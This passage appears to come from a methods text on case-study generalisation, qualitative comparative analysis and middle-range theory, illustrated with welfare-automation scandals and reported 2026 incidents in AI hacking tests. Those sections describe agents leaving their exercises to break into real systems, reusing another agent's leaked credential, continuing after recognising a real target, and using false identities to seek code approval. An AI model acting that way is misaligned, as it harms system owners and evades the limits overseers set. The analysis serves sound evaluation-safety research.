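The four developers' cases form one cluster, so *n* and *m* are both 4. They count as four cases if *ρ* is 0, 1.6 if *ρ* is 0.5, and one if *ρ* is 1.

The right value of *ρ* depends on the question. It is probably close to 1 for how the models got online, because the contractor's set-up was responsible. It may be much lower for whether a model stops when it recognises a real target, since the developers trained their models separately. The incident is still poor evidence of differences in skill, because Irregular says the website was so poorly secured that most advanced models could easily break into it.

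AISI's ten runs are not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours that came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. OpenAI says its model reused a credential that another developer's agent had left behind. Anthropologists face a similar difficulty, called Galton's problem, in which two societies may share a custom only because one copied it from the other.

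The same model, Mythos 5, was responsible for one of Anthropic's incidents and for 17 of AISI's 19 actions. The two groups of cases therefore provide fewer separate observations of how models in general behave than the list of organisations suggests.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that two in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". The later disclosures by Meta and Google are weaker evidence of a pattern than they would be if each company had used a different contractor.

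### Counting the runs

AISI and Anthropic both reported how many runs they examined, so their rates can be compared. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of AISI's 122 runs (8.2 per cent). In Anthropic's first review, 6 of 141,006 runs led to a break-in (about 1 in 23,500). AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times as high.

AISI and Anthropic measured their incident rates differently, so that ratio does not mean that AISI's testing was 1,900 times as dangerous. All of AISI's runs used one difficult exercise with open internet access, while Anthropic's count covers every run in which Claude could have obtained access. AISI also counted unsuccessful attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only cases in which a model got into a real system. A researcher comparing the two would need to apply the same definition of an incident to runs of similar exercises.

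A count also depends on how thorough the search is. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, which had happened in January. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that the automated search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. According to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Anthropic had left a set of test sessions out of the first review. Either way, the original numerator was too low, and if the sessions were left out, the denominator was too low as well.

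Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but that rate is meaningful only if each transcript could have contained such an incident. Adding transcripts in which a break-in was impossible would lower the rate without making any test safer.

Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent), one of its 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 per cent) and none of its 44 with the other five models. It would be rash to rank the models on these figures, because later agents built on what earlier ones had left. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, and a fair ranking would have to account for how those runs were spread across the models.

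Meta and Google did not report the number of runs. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but The Record points out that it did not say how many there were in total. The set of known cases may therefore be incomplete.

### Four ways to generalise

Bennett describes four ways to generalise from case studies. The simplest is to study a typical case. A researcher might choose a benefit office whose error rate is close to what a statistical model predicts, and check whether review works there as the theory describes. If it does, she has more reason to believe that review causes the lower error rates in similar offices.

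But the office may only look typical. It might have an unusually careful manager and unusually bad data, whose effects cancel out. Bennett suggests studying several apparently typical cases to reduce this risk. Even one typical case is hard to identify among the test incidents, because nobody has a list of the hacking tests in which models could reach the internet.

Another approach is to choose a case in which a theory is especially likely or unlikely to hold. The theory's scope should be narrowed if it fails where it should have succeeded easily, and can be widened if it succeeds despite strong opposing influences. An expected result gives little reason to change the scope, as in Bennett's example of the 2014 Ebola outbreak. The United States had money, capacity and a president who could act alone, and it mobilised, while the World Health Organization lacked these advantages and did little.

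Opus 4.7 is close to a most-likely case for the theory that a model will stop once it knows its target is real. It had its usual safety training, and its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised that its target was real in all four runs, but it carried on. Knowing that a target is real is therefore not enough to make every model stop, at least when its task is to attack something.

The maintainer's refusal is nearer to a least-likely case for human review, because an agent was using several false identities to obtain approval. The maintainer could inspect the code itself, and the change needed approval to take effect. These are the two conditions in the draft regularity about human review, so the case gives some reason to extend that regularity beyond welfare. It is only one case, and AISI warns that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. This approach also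 misleads if a researcher judges what was likely after learning the outcome.

A researcher can also generalise from the mechanism, because knowing how a cause works indicates where else to expect it. Bennett imagines a voter who unexpectedly chooses a candidate because the candidate is her sister-in-law. This explanation is convincing but will apply to very few other voters. Darwin's theory of natural selection came from observing several species of bird, but its mechanisms operate in all living things.

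Knowing the mechanism can also change how we interpret a single bad result. In 2012, a child named Emily Whitehead nearly died within days of receiving an experimental treatment in which doctors alter a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. Her doctors found that one inflammatory protein had risen to 1,000 times its normal level, a sign that the altered cells were destroying the cancer. A drug that blocks the protein saved her, and she was free of cancer seven years later. If the doctors had considered only whether she was getting better or worse, they might have decided that the treatment did not work.

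In several of the test incidents, the agent could not complete its task in the intended way and looked for another way to do it. Two of Anthropic's first three incidents began when a model had trouble reaching its simulated target. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software kept the session going. Some of AISI's agents believed their task had no legitimate solution, and unsolvable tasks also contributed to the Hugging Face incident.

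If this mechanism is right, an agent with a blocked task and an open connection might also exceed its authority in ordinary office work. This is uncertain because these agents had been told to attack something, whereas an agent that cannot book a meeting room may just report the problem. Generalising from a mechanism fails when some other condition stops the mechanism from operating.

Typological theory combines these ideas. The researcher defines the outcome, lists the conditions that matter according to existing theories, and treats each combination as a type. She sorts the known cases into these types, chooses some to study, and uses process tracing to check whether each followed the expected path. Bennett's example is how governments respond to epidemics. He expects governments to be more likely to quarantine whole areas if a disease is airborne, and more likely to isolate only the sick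 if the health system is strong. A country with a weak health system and an airborne disease belongs to a different type from one with a strong system and a disease that spreads by touch.

For tests with an open internet connection, two relevant conditions are whether the agent has explicit limits on using the connection and whether anyone monitors the run live. Together they give four types of test. The Anthropic and AISI incidents both belong to the type with neither control, and Meta and Google have disclosed too little to place theirs. With no known cases of the other three types, this comparison can't show whether either control would have helped. The problem grows quickly with more conditions, because six yes-or-no conditions give 64 types, far more than the number of well-documented incidents.

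### Deviant cases and successes

A deviant case has an outcome that existing theories do not predict. Bennett recommends studying such cases to find conditions the theories have left out. For example, close study of HIV patients who responded much better than others led researchers to a combination of drugs given earlier in the disease.

The blocked-task explanation also has deviant cases. In some AISI runs, the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise as intended but still acted outside the exercise. Something else must have contributed, perhaps a tendency to try every available route, or material that an earlier agent had left behind. Runs in which the agent faced an apparently impossible task and stayed within the exercise would be just as informative, so a researcher would also need transcripts of uneventful runs.

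Models that stop may be under-represented in the public record. According to ETV Bharat, Google said it had not needed to announce its incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended.

Studying only successes creates the opposite problem. Suppose 200 testing firms each have a 5 per cent chance of an incident every year, whatever precautions they take. After five years, about 155 of them will have had no incidents, because 0.95⁵ is 77 per cent. A researcher who visited only those firms might recommend weekly security meetings to everyone because most of the firms hold them, without learning that the other 45 do too. Bennett warns that this has happened in business research, where companies that researchers had praised for their "best practices" later performed at or below average.

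### The generalisation that survives

The test incidents support a narrow claim about one safety measure, which is to rely on instructions to keep an agent inside an exercise:

> This claim applies to AI agents that attempt hacking exercises with some of their usual safeguards switched off (S). If an agent can reach the internet and nobody monitors the run live (C), instructions that describe the exercise (I) do not reliably keep the agent away from real systems (O). One reason is that the agent may look beyond its assigned target for another way to complete the task (M). The evidence comes from tests between January and July 2026 (T).

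"Do not reliably" is a modest claim, so a few well-documented failures are enough to support it. It does not depend on the uncertain rates or on treating four developers' disclosures as independent. It also covers both routes to the outcome, since Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access and AISI told its agents which simulated networks they could attack. The tests' instructions did not spell out how the agents could use the internet, so clearer instructions might work better. Anthropic thinks its models probably would not have gone online if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

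The mechanism is the least certain part. An evaluator could test it by running the same exercise on a sealed network with imitation outside systems, randomly assigning each agent a solvable or unsolvable version. The evaluator would need to delete whatever each agent left behind before the next one started. If agents went beyond their assigned target just as often in the solvable version, blocked tasks would not explain the behaviour.

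## Qualitative comparative analysis of combined conditions

In the earlier table of four offices, reviewers caught errors only if they had both payslips and time. Mill's methods could not show this because they test one condition at a time. The American sociologist Charles Ragin developed qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) in the 1980s to find such combinations. The researcher describes each case as a combination of conditions and groups cases that share the same combination, much as in typological theory. She then follows a fixed logical procedure to find a shorter description of the combinations that lead to the outcome.

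The results are claims about which conditions are necessary or sufficient for an outcome. A condition is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always occurs with it. A combination can be sufficient without being necessary, because other combinations may lead to the same outcome. Ragin (2006), in *Set Relations in Social Research*, gives the example that democracies do not go to war with each other. Many other pairs of countries are also at peace, which weakens the correlation between shared democracy and peace but does not count against the claim that shared democracy is sufficient for peace.

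### A worked truth table

This example uses 14 invented benefit offices. In each, an officer reviews penalties proposed by software, and the outcome (O) is that officers catch wrongful decisions. The three conditions are whether officers have the authority to overturn a penalty (A), whether they have enough time per case (T), and whether the agency notifies the person affected before the penalty takes effect (N). QCA lists every possible combination of these conditions in a truth table.

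| Authority (A) | Time (T) | Notice (N) | Review catches wrongful decisions (O) | Offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| No | No | No | No | 3 |
| No | Yes | No | Not observed | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | Not observed | 0 |

If two successful combinations differ in only one condition, that condition made no difference there and the researcher can drop it. The top two rows differ only in notice, so they reduce to "authority and time". The first and third rows differ only in time, so they reduce to "authority and notice". Nothing else can go, and the result is that review catches wrongful decisions if officers have

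authority and time, or authority and notice.

The two routes may work differently. An officer with enough time can find the mistake herself, and a claimant who has received notice can point it out to her. Both routes work only if she can overturn the penalty.

The failures need a separate analysis because the causes of failure are not always the reverse of the causes of success. If both unobserved combinations would also fail, the failures here reduce to "no authority, or neither time nor notice".

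### Consistency and coverage

Real cases rarely fit so neatly, so Ragin uses two measures of fit. Consistency is the share of cases with a combination that also have the outcome. Coverage is the share of cases with the outcome that also have the combination.

consistency = cases with both ÷ cases with the combination

coverage = cases with both ÷ cases with the outcome

Five offices have authority and time, and review works in all five, so the consistency is 5/5. Review works in seven offices overall, so the coverage is 5/7, or 71 per cent. The combination of authority and notice has the same consistency and coverage. Three offices have all three conditions, so each pair covers two successes that the other does not.

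A combination of conditions can have high consistency but low coverage. Ragin imagines Americans with excellent school records, rich and educated parents and Ivy League degrees. All of them may avoid poverty, but they are a tiny fraction of the people who do. Likewise, a researcher could describe one excellent benefit office in such detail that the description has perfect consistency but accounts for almost none of the other successes.

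Ragin finds it hard to maintain that a combination is even roughly sufficient when its consistency is below 0.75. A score above 0.75 is not enough by itself to show sufficiency. For example, authority alone has a consistency of 7/9, or 0.78, but review failed in both offices that had authority without time or notice.

The number of cases matters too. Ragin would be more impressed by 17 successes in 20 cases than by three in three. A combination that succeeds 65 per cent of the time would produce three successes in three cases 27 per cent of the time, but 17 or more in 20 only about 4 per cent of the time. By this test, the five out of five for authority and time is also weak evidence, because a 65 per cent success rate would produce it 12 per cent of the time.

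For necessity, the two formulas are swapped. All seven successful offices had authority, so authority's consistency as a necessary condition is 7/7, and its coverage is 7/9. Low coverage indicates that a necessary condition is trivial, as with internet access in the AISI tests, which had a consistency of 10/10 but a coverage of 10/122, or 8 per cent.

### Fuzzy sets and calibration

The truth table uses crisp sets, in which an office either has enough time per case or does not. Ragin later added fuzzy sets, in which a case can belong to a set by degrees from 0 (fully out) to 1 (fully in), with 0.5 as the crossover point. A case's membership in a combination is the lowest of its memberships in the separate conditions, since an office with ample time and almost no authority barely has "authority and time". If *xᵢ* is case *i*'s membership in the combination and *yᵢ* its membership in the outcome,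 the formulas become

consistency = Σ min(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) / Σ *xᵢ*

coverage = Σ min(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) / Σ *yᵢ*

With scores of only 0 and 1, they give the same results as counting cases. Three more invented offices show the calculation:

| Office | Authority | Time | Authority and time (*x*) | Review catches errors (*y*) | Lower of *x* and *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
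| Q | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The consistency is 1.3/1.5, or 0.87, and the coverage is 1.3/1.6, or 0.81. Only office Q counts against sufficiency, because its membership is higher in the combination than in the outcome.

Calibration turns raw facts into these scores. The researcher chooses the values that count as fully out, the crossover and fully in, for example five, 15 and 30 minutes per case. Ragin insists that these anchors come from knowledge of the subject, not from the highest and lowest values in the data. An office that allows four minutes per case doesn't give its officers enough time, even if it is the most generous in the sample. He also wants researchers to make the procedure open and replicable, and *QCA Research Notes* (Ragin, 2024) has a section on documenting it.

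Fuzzy scores still require a sharp cutoff. Krogslund, Choi and Poertner (2015) point out in *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground* that the researcher still has to sort the cases into the rows of a truth table. Offices with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 for time therefore end up in different rows.

### What to assume about combinations nobody has seen

No office in the example had only time or only notice. *Why simulations are appropriate for evaluating Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Rohlfing, 2015) explains three ways to treat such gaps. The conservative solution simplifies only the observed successes, as above. The parsimonious solution lets the researcher assume whichever outcomes for the unobserved combinations give the shortest answer. The intermediate solution allows only assumptions that fit what the researcher already expects, for instance that more time should not make review worse.

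If the unobserved rows may be used freely, three equally short solutions fit all 14 offices:

- authority and time, or authority and notice
- authority and time, or notice without enough time
- authority and notice, or time without notice

The second solution implies that review would succeed with notice alone, which would encourage an agency to send letters instead of giving its officers any authority. But review failed in the two offices that had notice and time without authority, so the solution can hold only if giving officers more time stops review from working. The third solution has the same fault, except that adding notice would have to make review fail. An intermediate solution would exclude both on the basis of the researcher's expectations, because the data cannot show which solution is correct.

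Rohlfing shows that the conservative solution also depends on an assumption. To keep authority in "authority and time", the researcher must assume that time alone would not have been enough, although no office had only time. She would learn more from an office with time but neither authority nor notice than from another office with all three conditions.

### One changed case

If review had failed in one of the three offices that met all the conditions, the consistency of "authority and time" and of "authority and notice" would each fall from 5/5 to 4/5, which is still above 0.75.

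But the researcher must also decide how to classify the top row of the table, which now has two successes and one failure, a consistency of 0.67. If her threshold for a row is 0.65, it counts as a success and the solution does not change. If her threshold is 0.75, it counts as a failure, and the conservative solution becomes

authority and time without notice, or authority and notice without time.

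An agency that followed this solution would give its officers one form of help and deliberately withhold the other. The parsimonious solution is even stranger, because it drops authority and requires only that exactly one of time and notice be present. A reader who judged by consistency alone would choose the wrong solution, because these have a consistency of 4/4, against 6/7 for the sensible one. Their lower coverage, 4/6 against 6/6, should make the reader doubt them.

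TASO's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis briefing* describes such contradictory rows as normal and advises evaluators to return to the cases. One remedy is to add a condition. For example, the researcher might discover that officers in the failed office could not see payslips, and could use process tracing to check whether that caused the failure. However, a fourth condition doubles the table to 16 rows and leaves more of them empty.

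### Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal and MiDAS

Three well-investigated scandals show how much judgement the coding takes. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reports with tax records, spread their annual income evenly over the year, and required them to disprove the debts that resulted. In the Netherlands, the tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and made many repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a model that scored applications for risk, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones. Michigan's fraud program, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), has to count as two cases because it made some findings alone and others with an investigator.

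| Condition | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS alone | MiDAS with an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority (A) | No | Disputable | No | Probably yes |
| Time (T) | No reviewer | Unclear | No reviewer | Unclear |
| Notice (N) | Disputable | Disputable | Disputable | Disputable |
| Review caught wrongful decisions (O) | No | No | No | Disputable |

The dispute over authority in the Dutch case is about which powers an officer needed. She could reject the model's suspicion if the parents' papers were in order, so she had authority if that means the power to clear a family. But if she found a small gap in the papers, the tax authority read the law as requiring the parents to repay the whole benefit, and until 2019 the highest administrative court agreed. She therefore lacked authority if it means the power to choose a proportionate response.

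Whether people had notice is disputable in all four cases. Robodebt sent letters, but some went to old addresses, and early ones did not clearly explain how the government would calculate a debt if nobody replied. MiDAS sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked, and treated silence as grounds for a fraud finding. Dutch parents received decisions but struggled to learn what they had done wrong. All four cases had notice if that means the agency sent something, but probably none did if it means a person could understand the accusation in time to answer it.

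That choice could determine which solution fits the cases. Coding Robodebt as having notice would put it in the row with notice alone, which none of the 14 invented offices occupy. Its failure there would rule out the solution "authority and time, or notice without enough time". Coding it as having no notice would put it in the same row as the three offices that lacked every condition, where it would add almost no information.

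The time condition doesn't apply to systems that have no reviewer. Scoring it as a no would treat those systems as if they had a reviewer who was rushed. It would be better to limit the analysis to systems with a reviewer, which excludes Robodebt and most of MiDAS.

The outcome is hard to code for findings that an investigator also handled. Investigators evidently missed thousands of mistakes, but the agency did not report how many wrong findings they stopped, so a researcher cannot calculate what share they caught.

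Whether these systems count as AI depends on the definition. Under the EU AI Act, an AI system must infer how to produce its output, and the Act's recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people. This definition excludes the averaging in Robodebt and MiDAS. The Dutch risk model qualifies because it learned from past applications, although many families came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies, not through the model. A researcher who studied only AI would have one case left, and that case is only partly about AI. If she includes automated decisions more broadly, she needs a separate argument for applying the result to systems that learn.

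Even with agreed codes, these cases could not support a QCA of success because none is a clear success. If all four are coded as failures, every combination of conditions among them appears as a perfectly consistent route to failure, and so does any irrelevant feature they share. Incident records are distorted because they leave out successes, so the analysis would need successful cases from other sources, such as audits of agencies where review worked.

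### Tests for false positives

The most damaging criticism of QCA is that it finds patterns in noise. In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis in Critical Perspective*, Lucas and Szatrowski (2014) ran QCA on several data sets they had created with known causes. It found the correct causal explanation in three of 70 solutions, and they concluded that researchers should abandon the method.

Krogslund and colleagues repeated three published studies but added a condition made of random numbers. If QCA could separate causes from noise, it should have discarded it. Instead, the random numbers appeared in 75.2 per cent of the results for a study of welfare spending in South Korea, 99 per cent for one of trade reform in Latin America, and 100 per cent for one of European governments' views on a common foreign policy.

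The 14 invented offices show how this happens. Toss a coin for each office and record heads or tails as a fourth condition. The conservative solution can leave out the coin only if both heads and tails turn up in each of the three successful rows. That has a probability of 1/2 for each row with two offices and 3/4 for the row with three, so the chance is

1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 19%.

The coin therefore becomes part of the supposed explanation 81 per cent of the time. Real causes remain in the solution, but the coin adds a false restriction ("authority and time, if the coin shows heads") that would make an agency think the finding did not apply to it.

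Krogslund and colleagues also varied the thresholds. In the Korean study, a model with three conditions produced nine different solutions. In the Latin American one, raising the consistency threshold from 0.75 to 0.77 added weak economic growth to the explanation. It is hard to see how knowledge of Latin America could justify choosing 0.75 over 0.77.

These tests overstate the problem for a careful user. Krogslund and colleagues drew their thresholds at random between 0 and 1, many of them far below Ragin's floor of 0.75, so the percentages mix defensible analyses with ones that nobody should run. The Latin American results also held up when the crossover points moved by up to 5 per cent, provided the consistency threshold was above 0.5. Krogslund and colleagues want researchers to show the results for a wide range of thresholds before arguing for their own choice, but they do not call for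 an end to QCA.

Some defenders replied that simulations are unfair because QCA requires knowledge of the cases, and invented data come with none. Rohlfing rejects this defence because the truth table would be unnecessary if knowledge of the cases could identify every irrelevant condition in advance. He also criticises Lucas and Szatrowski, since a single simulated data set cannot show how a method performs in general, and elsewhere he refers to a notorious mistake in their first simulation. *The Usefulness of QCA Under Realist Assumptions* (2014), a reply in the same journal, attributes part of the disagreement to philosophy, because it takes a realist view of causes and Lucas and Szatrowski do not. Lucas and Szatrowski's figure of three in 70 is therefore a poor estimate of how often QCA fails, but the replies do not show that it succeeds.

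The risk is greater when there are few cases relative to the number of conditions. There are 3,432 ways to distribute seven successes among the 14 offices, and only 12 of them (0.35 per cent) leave every row with all successes or all failures. A table this consistent would be unlikely to arise by chance if the researcher had fixed her conditions beforehand. But if each office had its own row, no row could contain both a success and a failure, so QCA consistency would be perfect whatever the data. A study of six AI incidents with three or four conditions would often have no more than one incident in each row.

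A researcher can lose the protection of a larger sample by trying many sets of conditions. With 100 unrelated sets and the offices spread among the rows in the same way, the chance of at least one tidy table would be

1 − (1 − 0.0035)¹⁰⁰ = 30%.

In *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, Braumoeller (2017) warns that QCA involves many tests at once and has no built-in way to tell how likely a pattern is to be due to chance. In *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, Gibson and Vann (2016) turned the critics' random-data test into a check that researchers can run on their own studies.

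More cases make chance results less likely but may bring more errors into the data. *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis* uses simulations to show that QCA often needs large data sets to recover even a simple cause, and that it can be highly sensitive to errors, which are harder to avoid in larger data sets. Hug (2013) also warns in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis* that measurement error can change the results dramatically. This is a particular concern when researchers code AI incidents from news articles.

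### The dispute over solution types

In a second dispute, people who accept the logic of QCA disagree about which solution has a causal meaning. *Often Trusted But Never (Properly) Tested* criticises both the critics' simulations and the refusal to simulate. It runs its own tests with artificial data and concludes that the parsimonious solution is correct and the conservative and intermediate ones are not.

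On this view, a cause must make a difference to the outcome, so a solution that includes the coin is false. The conservative solution keeps the coin whenever the data lack an office with the opposite toss. The parsimonious solution may assume that the missing office would also have succeeded, so it can drop the coin and leave "authority and time, or authority and notice".

The parsimonious solution requires the kind of assumption that made notice alone sufficient. Defenders of the other solutions would rather include an unnecessary condition than rely on an assumed case that contradicts what they know. They consider the statement "authority and time, if the coin shows heads" cautious because it describes only offices that somebody has observed. *Introduction* (Haesebrouck and Thomann, 2022) opens a journal issue on this disagreement and connects it to different theories of causation.

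In advice on safety measures, an unnecessary condition may lead an agency to pay for something useless or to think the advice does not apply to it, while an omitted condition may lead it to introduce a review that cannot work. When wrongful penalties do serious harm, it makes sense to act on the more demanding solution while looking for the missing cases. Researchers should always report every solution that fits the data, because an agency that saw only "authority and time, or notice without enough time" would not know that the same data supported a more sensible reading.

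### Coincidence analysis

Coincidence analysis, developed by the philosopher Michael Baumgartner, follows the difference-making view throughout. QCA starts with complete combinations and removes conditions, whereas coincidence analysis starts with single conditions and adds others only when needed to account for the outcome. It has no separate conservative or intermediate solution.

Coincidence analysis would return the same three solutions for the 14 offices as the parsimonious version of QCA, because all three fit the data equally well. Its advantage is that it can find chains of causes. For example, notifying claimants might lead them to send in payslips, which might then let officers catch errors. QCA would treat notice and payslips as conditions side by side, but coincidence analysis can look for the sequence, provided the data include some offices with notice but no payslips and others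 with payslips but no notice.

Coincidence analysis also uses consistency and coverage, which can mislead when the data are noisy. If review works in 90 of 100 offices for some unrelated reason, any irrelevant condition will tend to have a consistency of about 0.9. *Evaluating Boolean relationships in Configurational Comparative Methods* (2024) argues that measures of fit should be sensitive to all the relevant evidence, to reduce the risk of wrong or incomplete models.

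### Applying the method to AI incidents

No published study appears to have applied QCA or coincidence analysis to a set of AI incidents. The public databases have too little information on safeguards and successes to support such a study. QCA is also hard to do well. Thomann, Ege and Paustyan (2022), in *Approaches to Qualitative Comparative Analysis and good practices*, found that its users too often fall short of good practice, even in fields with better data.

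A more promising subject would be a few dozen offices or companies that use similar systems, whether or not anything has gone wrong. To compare its teams of investigators this way, Michigan's agency would have needed records of each team's authority, time per case and notice to claimants, alongside the results of its re-examination. Someone who had not seen the reversal rates would have to code each team's conditions, and a second person would have to repeat the coding. If the two disagreed about a team, the researcher could run the analysis with each coding and see whether the solution changed.

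## Middle-range theory and the right level of generality

Suppose a study of Michigan's investigators found that they caught wrongful penalties when they had authority and time. A researcher could apply this finding to those investigators only, to benefit offices, to anyone who reviews an automated decision, or to checks in organisations generally. The wider versions would help more people if true, but they are also easier to word so loosely that no evidence could count against them.

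### Merton's proposal

Merton (1949), in *On Sociological Theories of the Middle Range*, objected to two habits among sociologists. Some were trying to build a single system that would explain all social behaviour, which Merton thought premature because even physics had no such system after centuries of cumulative research. Others stopped at detailed descriptions or isolated correlations. He wanted theories in between that would deal with one aspect of social life, stay close enough to observation to be tested, and explain several regularities.

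One of his examples concerns families hit by a disaster. The theory of relative deprivation starts from the idea that people judge their situation by comparing themselves with others like them, so a family with heavy losses may feel fairly fortunate if its neighbours lost even more. Common sense suggests instead that a family feels more deprived the more it loses. Research on disasters supported the theory, finding that the feeling of being better off than others rose with the size of the loss and declined only among those who had lost the most. The theory is not specific to disasters, so researchers can test it wherever people compare themselves with others.

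A middle-range claim is broader than a single finding, such as Michigan's reversal of 44 per cent of the penalties that investigators had handled, but narrower than the claim that technology always outruns human control. One example is that reviewers who rely on the same evidence as a system tend to repeat its mistakes. This could explain the Michigan result, and it also implies that a customer who checks an AI agent's plan against the agent's own account is likely to miss the agent's mistakes.

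Merton expected sociologists to combine small theories gradually into more general ones. He did not want them to stop at a collection of small theories, which might contradict one another.

### Sartori's ladder of abstraction

*Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (Sartori, 1970) examines what happens to a concept when researchers apply it to more cases. Sartori uses "extension" for the things a word applies to and "intension" for the properties those things must have. Removing a property usually lets the word cover more things, but it then gives less information about each of them. For example, "civil service" fits only countries with a modern state, "administration" fits more societies, and "staff" fits nearly all of them. Mair (2008) describes this as making concepts lighter so that they can travel farther.

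"Human review" can also be defined at different levels of the same ladder. At the bottom, it might mean that an officer decides each welfare penalty before it takes effect, using evidence the system did not have. If the definition leaves out welfare and the evidence, it also covers a customer who approves an agent's plan. If it also leaves out the requirement that the person decide anything, it covers the Australian officers whose software cancelled payments as soon as they had answered a different question.

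Sartori accepts climbing the ladder of abstraction to a more general concept if the researcher says which properties she has removed. He objects to "conceptual stretching", which means applying a word to new cases by blurring its meaning. An agency stretches the word "review" if it claims the benefits of binding review because an officer opened the file.

Sartori detects stretching by asking what a concept excludes. Some political scientists tried to explain politics everywhere through the activity of groups, but they never said what would not be a group. Their theory therefore applied to everything, and researchers who studied real groups had to rely on narrower ideas of their own.

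### One finding at four levels

In one study that Gagua and colleagues reviewed, audits at a fragmented Finnish organisation did not make anyone answerable for its system. The table starts with a finding like this and makes it more general.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Audits in this agency became paperwork | Records show that the agency changed or suspended systems because of audit findings |
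| Checks without enforcement become symbolic | Checks that nobody has to act on regularly change decisions |
| Organisations separate formal structure from practice when outside demands conflict with their work | Organisations follow inconvenient demands as faithfully in practice as convenient ones |
| Context matters | Nothing |

An investigator with access to the agency's records could settle the lowest claim, but it gives other agencies no advice.

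The claim about enforcement also applies to ethics boards, impact assessments and human review. It needs a definition of enforcement that doesn't depend on the result, such as the power to suspend the system until the agency has dealt with a finding. The claim doesn't cover checks that do have enforcement, so the UK visa case is not a counterexample. The reviewers in that case had the power to reject the software's accusations but still accepted far too many.

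The third claim comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt the rules and departments outsiders expect because doing so makes them look legitimate. If the rules get in the way of the work, the organisation keeps them on paper and carries on much as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling, and symbolic compliance with a safety measure is one form of it.

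Decoupling theory gives a reason why checks become symbolic, so some of its predictions differ from those of the enforcement claim. If an audit has no enforcement but finds the errors that cause staff the most trouble, the enforcement claim predicts that the audit will become symbolic, but decoupling theory gives no reason to expect this. If an audit has enforcement but makes managers miss their targets, decoupling theory predicts that they will look for a way to satisfy the enforcer without changing much. A researcher could compare the two theories by studying both kinds of audit.

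Some evidence already counts against the widest version of decoupling theory. The Munro Review, a 2011 inquiry into child protection that Cartwright (2020) quotes in *Middle-range theory*, found that guidance, targets and local rules had become so extensive that practitioners had less capacity to work directly with families, and that services had become too standardised to meet children's varied needs. The demands conflicted with the work but still changed it for the worse. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to protect decoupling by avoiding close inspection, so the theory may hold only where outsiders cannot easily see what staff do.

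The claim that "context matters" is compatible with any result. Suppose three agencies introduce audits without enforcement, and each either acts on the findings or ignores them, which gives eight possible patterns. The claim that unenforced checks always become symbolic fits only the pattern in which all three agencies ignore the findings. "Context matters" fits the six patterns in which the agencies differ, and its defenders can explain the other two by supposing that the agencies' contexts were alike in the relevant ways.

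A claim can be general without being empty. Widening its subject from audits to all checks makes it easier to refute, because more cases could count against it. It becomes harder to refute if the predicted result is widened to allow more outcomes. "Context matters" covers every measure but predicts only that something will make a difference. It is still a useful reminder to look for conditions, and Sartori allows that concepts without limits can serve as chapter headings.

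### Mechanisms and prediction

Cartwright became interested in middle-range theory because official advice on "what works" helped policymakers so little with prediction. She describes such theories as intermediate in how abstract their concepts are and how many cases they cover. Her main example is the theory that democracies do not go to war with each other, which is broader than an account of one crisis and much narrower than Marxism.

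She illustrates the problem using Read 180, a literacy programme used in American schools. A government clearing house reports strong evidence that it improves comprehension. The rating rests on six studies, three with positive results and three indeterminate. The head of a Californian school with many recent immigrants from China can't tell from this whether the programme would bring her pupils up to the expected level. More studies of the same kind might not help, because they could all come from schools unlike hers.

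Cartwright argues that the structure of a setting determines what can cause what. Pressing a lever lowers the bread in a toaster but flushes a toilet. In a benefit office, the structure includes which records officers can see and whether the software waits for their decision. Predicting the effects of human review therefore requires a theory of how review works and what kind of office allows it to work that way.

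"Mechanism" can refer to this structure, but Cartwright identifies two other uses. One is the chain of steps from cause to effect, in which an officer opens a payslip, sees that it contradicts the system and refuses the penalty. The other is a general tendency that explains why a step occurs, such as the tendency of political leaders to do what keeps them in office. A planner can use the chain to check whether every step is possible in her office. She can judge from the tendency whether people there are likely to act as the theory expects.

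Sometimes a planner can rely on what Cartwright calls a marker, a visible sign that a setting has the right structure. We can tell an acorn from a nasturtium seed without knowing the biology that makes the acorn grow into an oak. Democracy may be a marker for pairs of countries that settle their disputes peacefully. But some scholars attribute the peace to shared culture or to the Cold War, and if they are right, spreading democracy may not lead to more peace.

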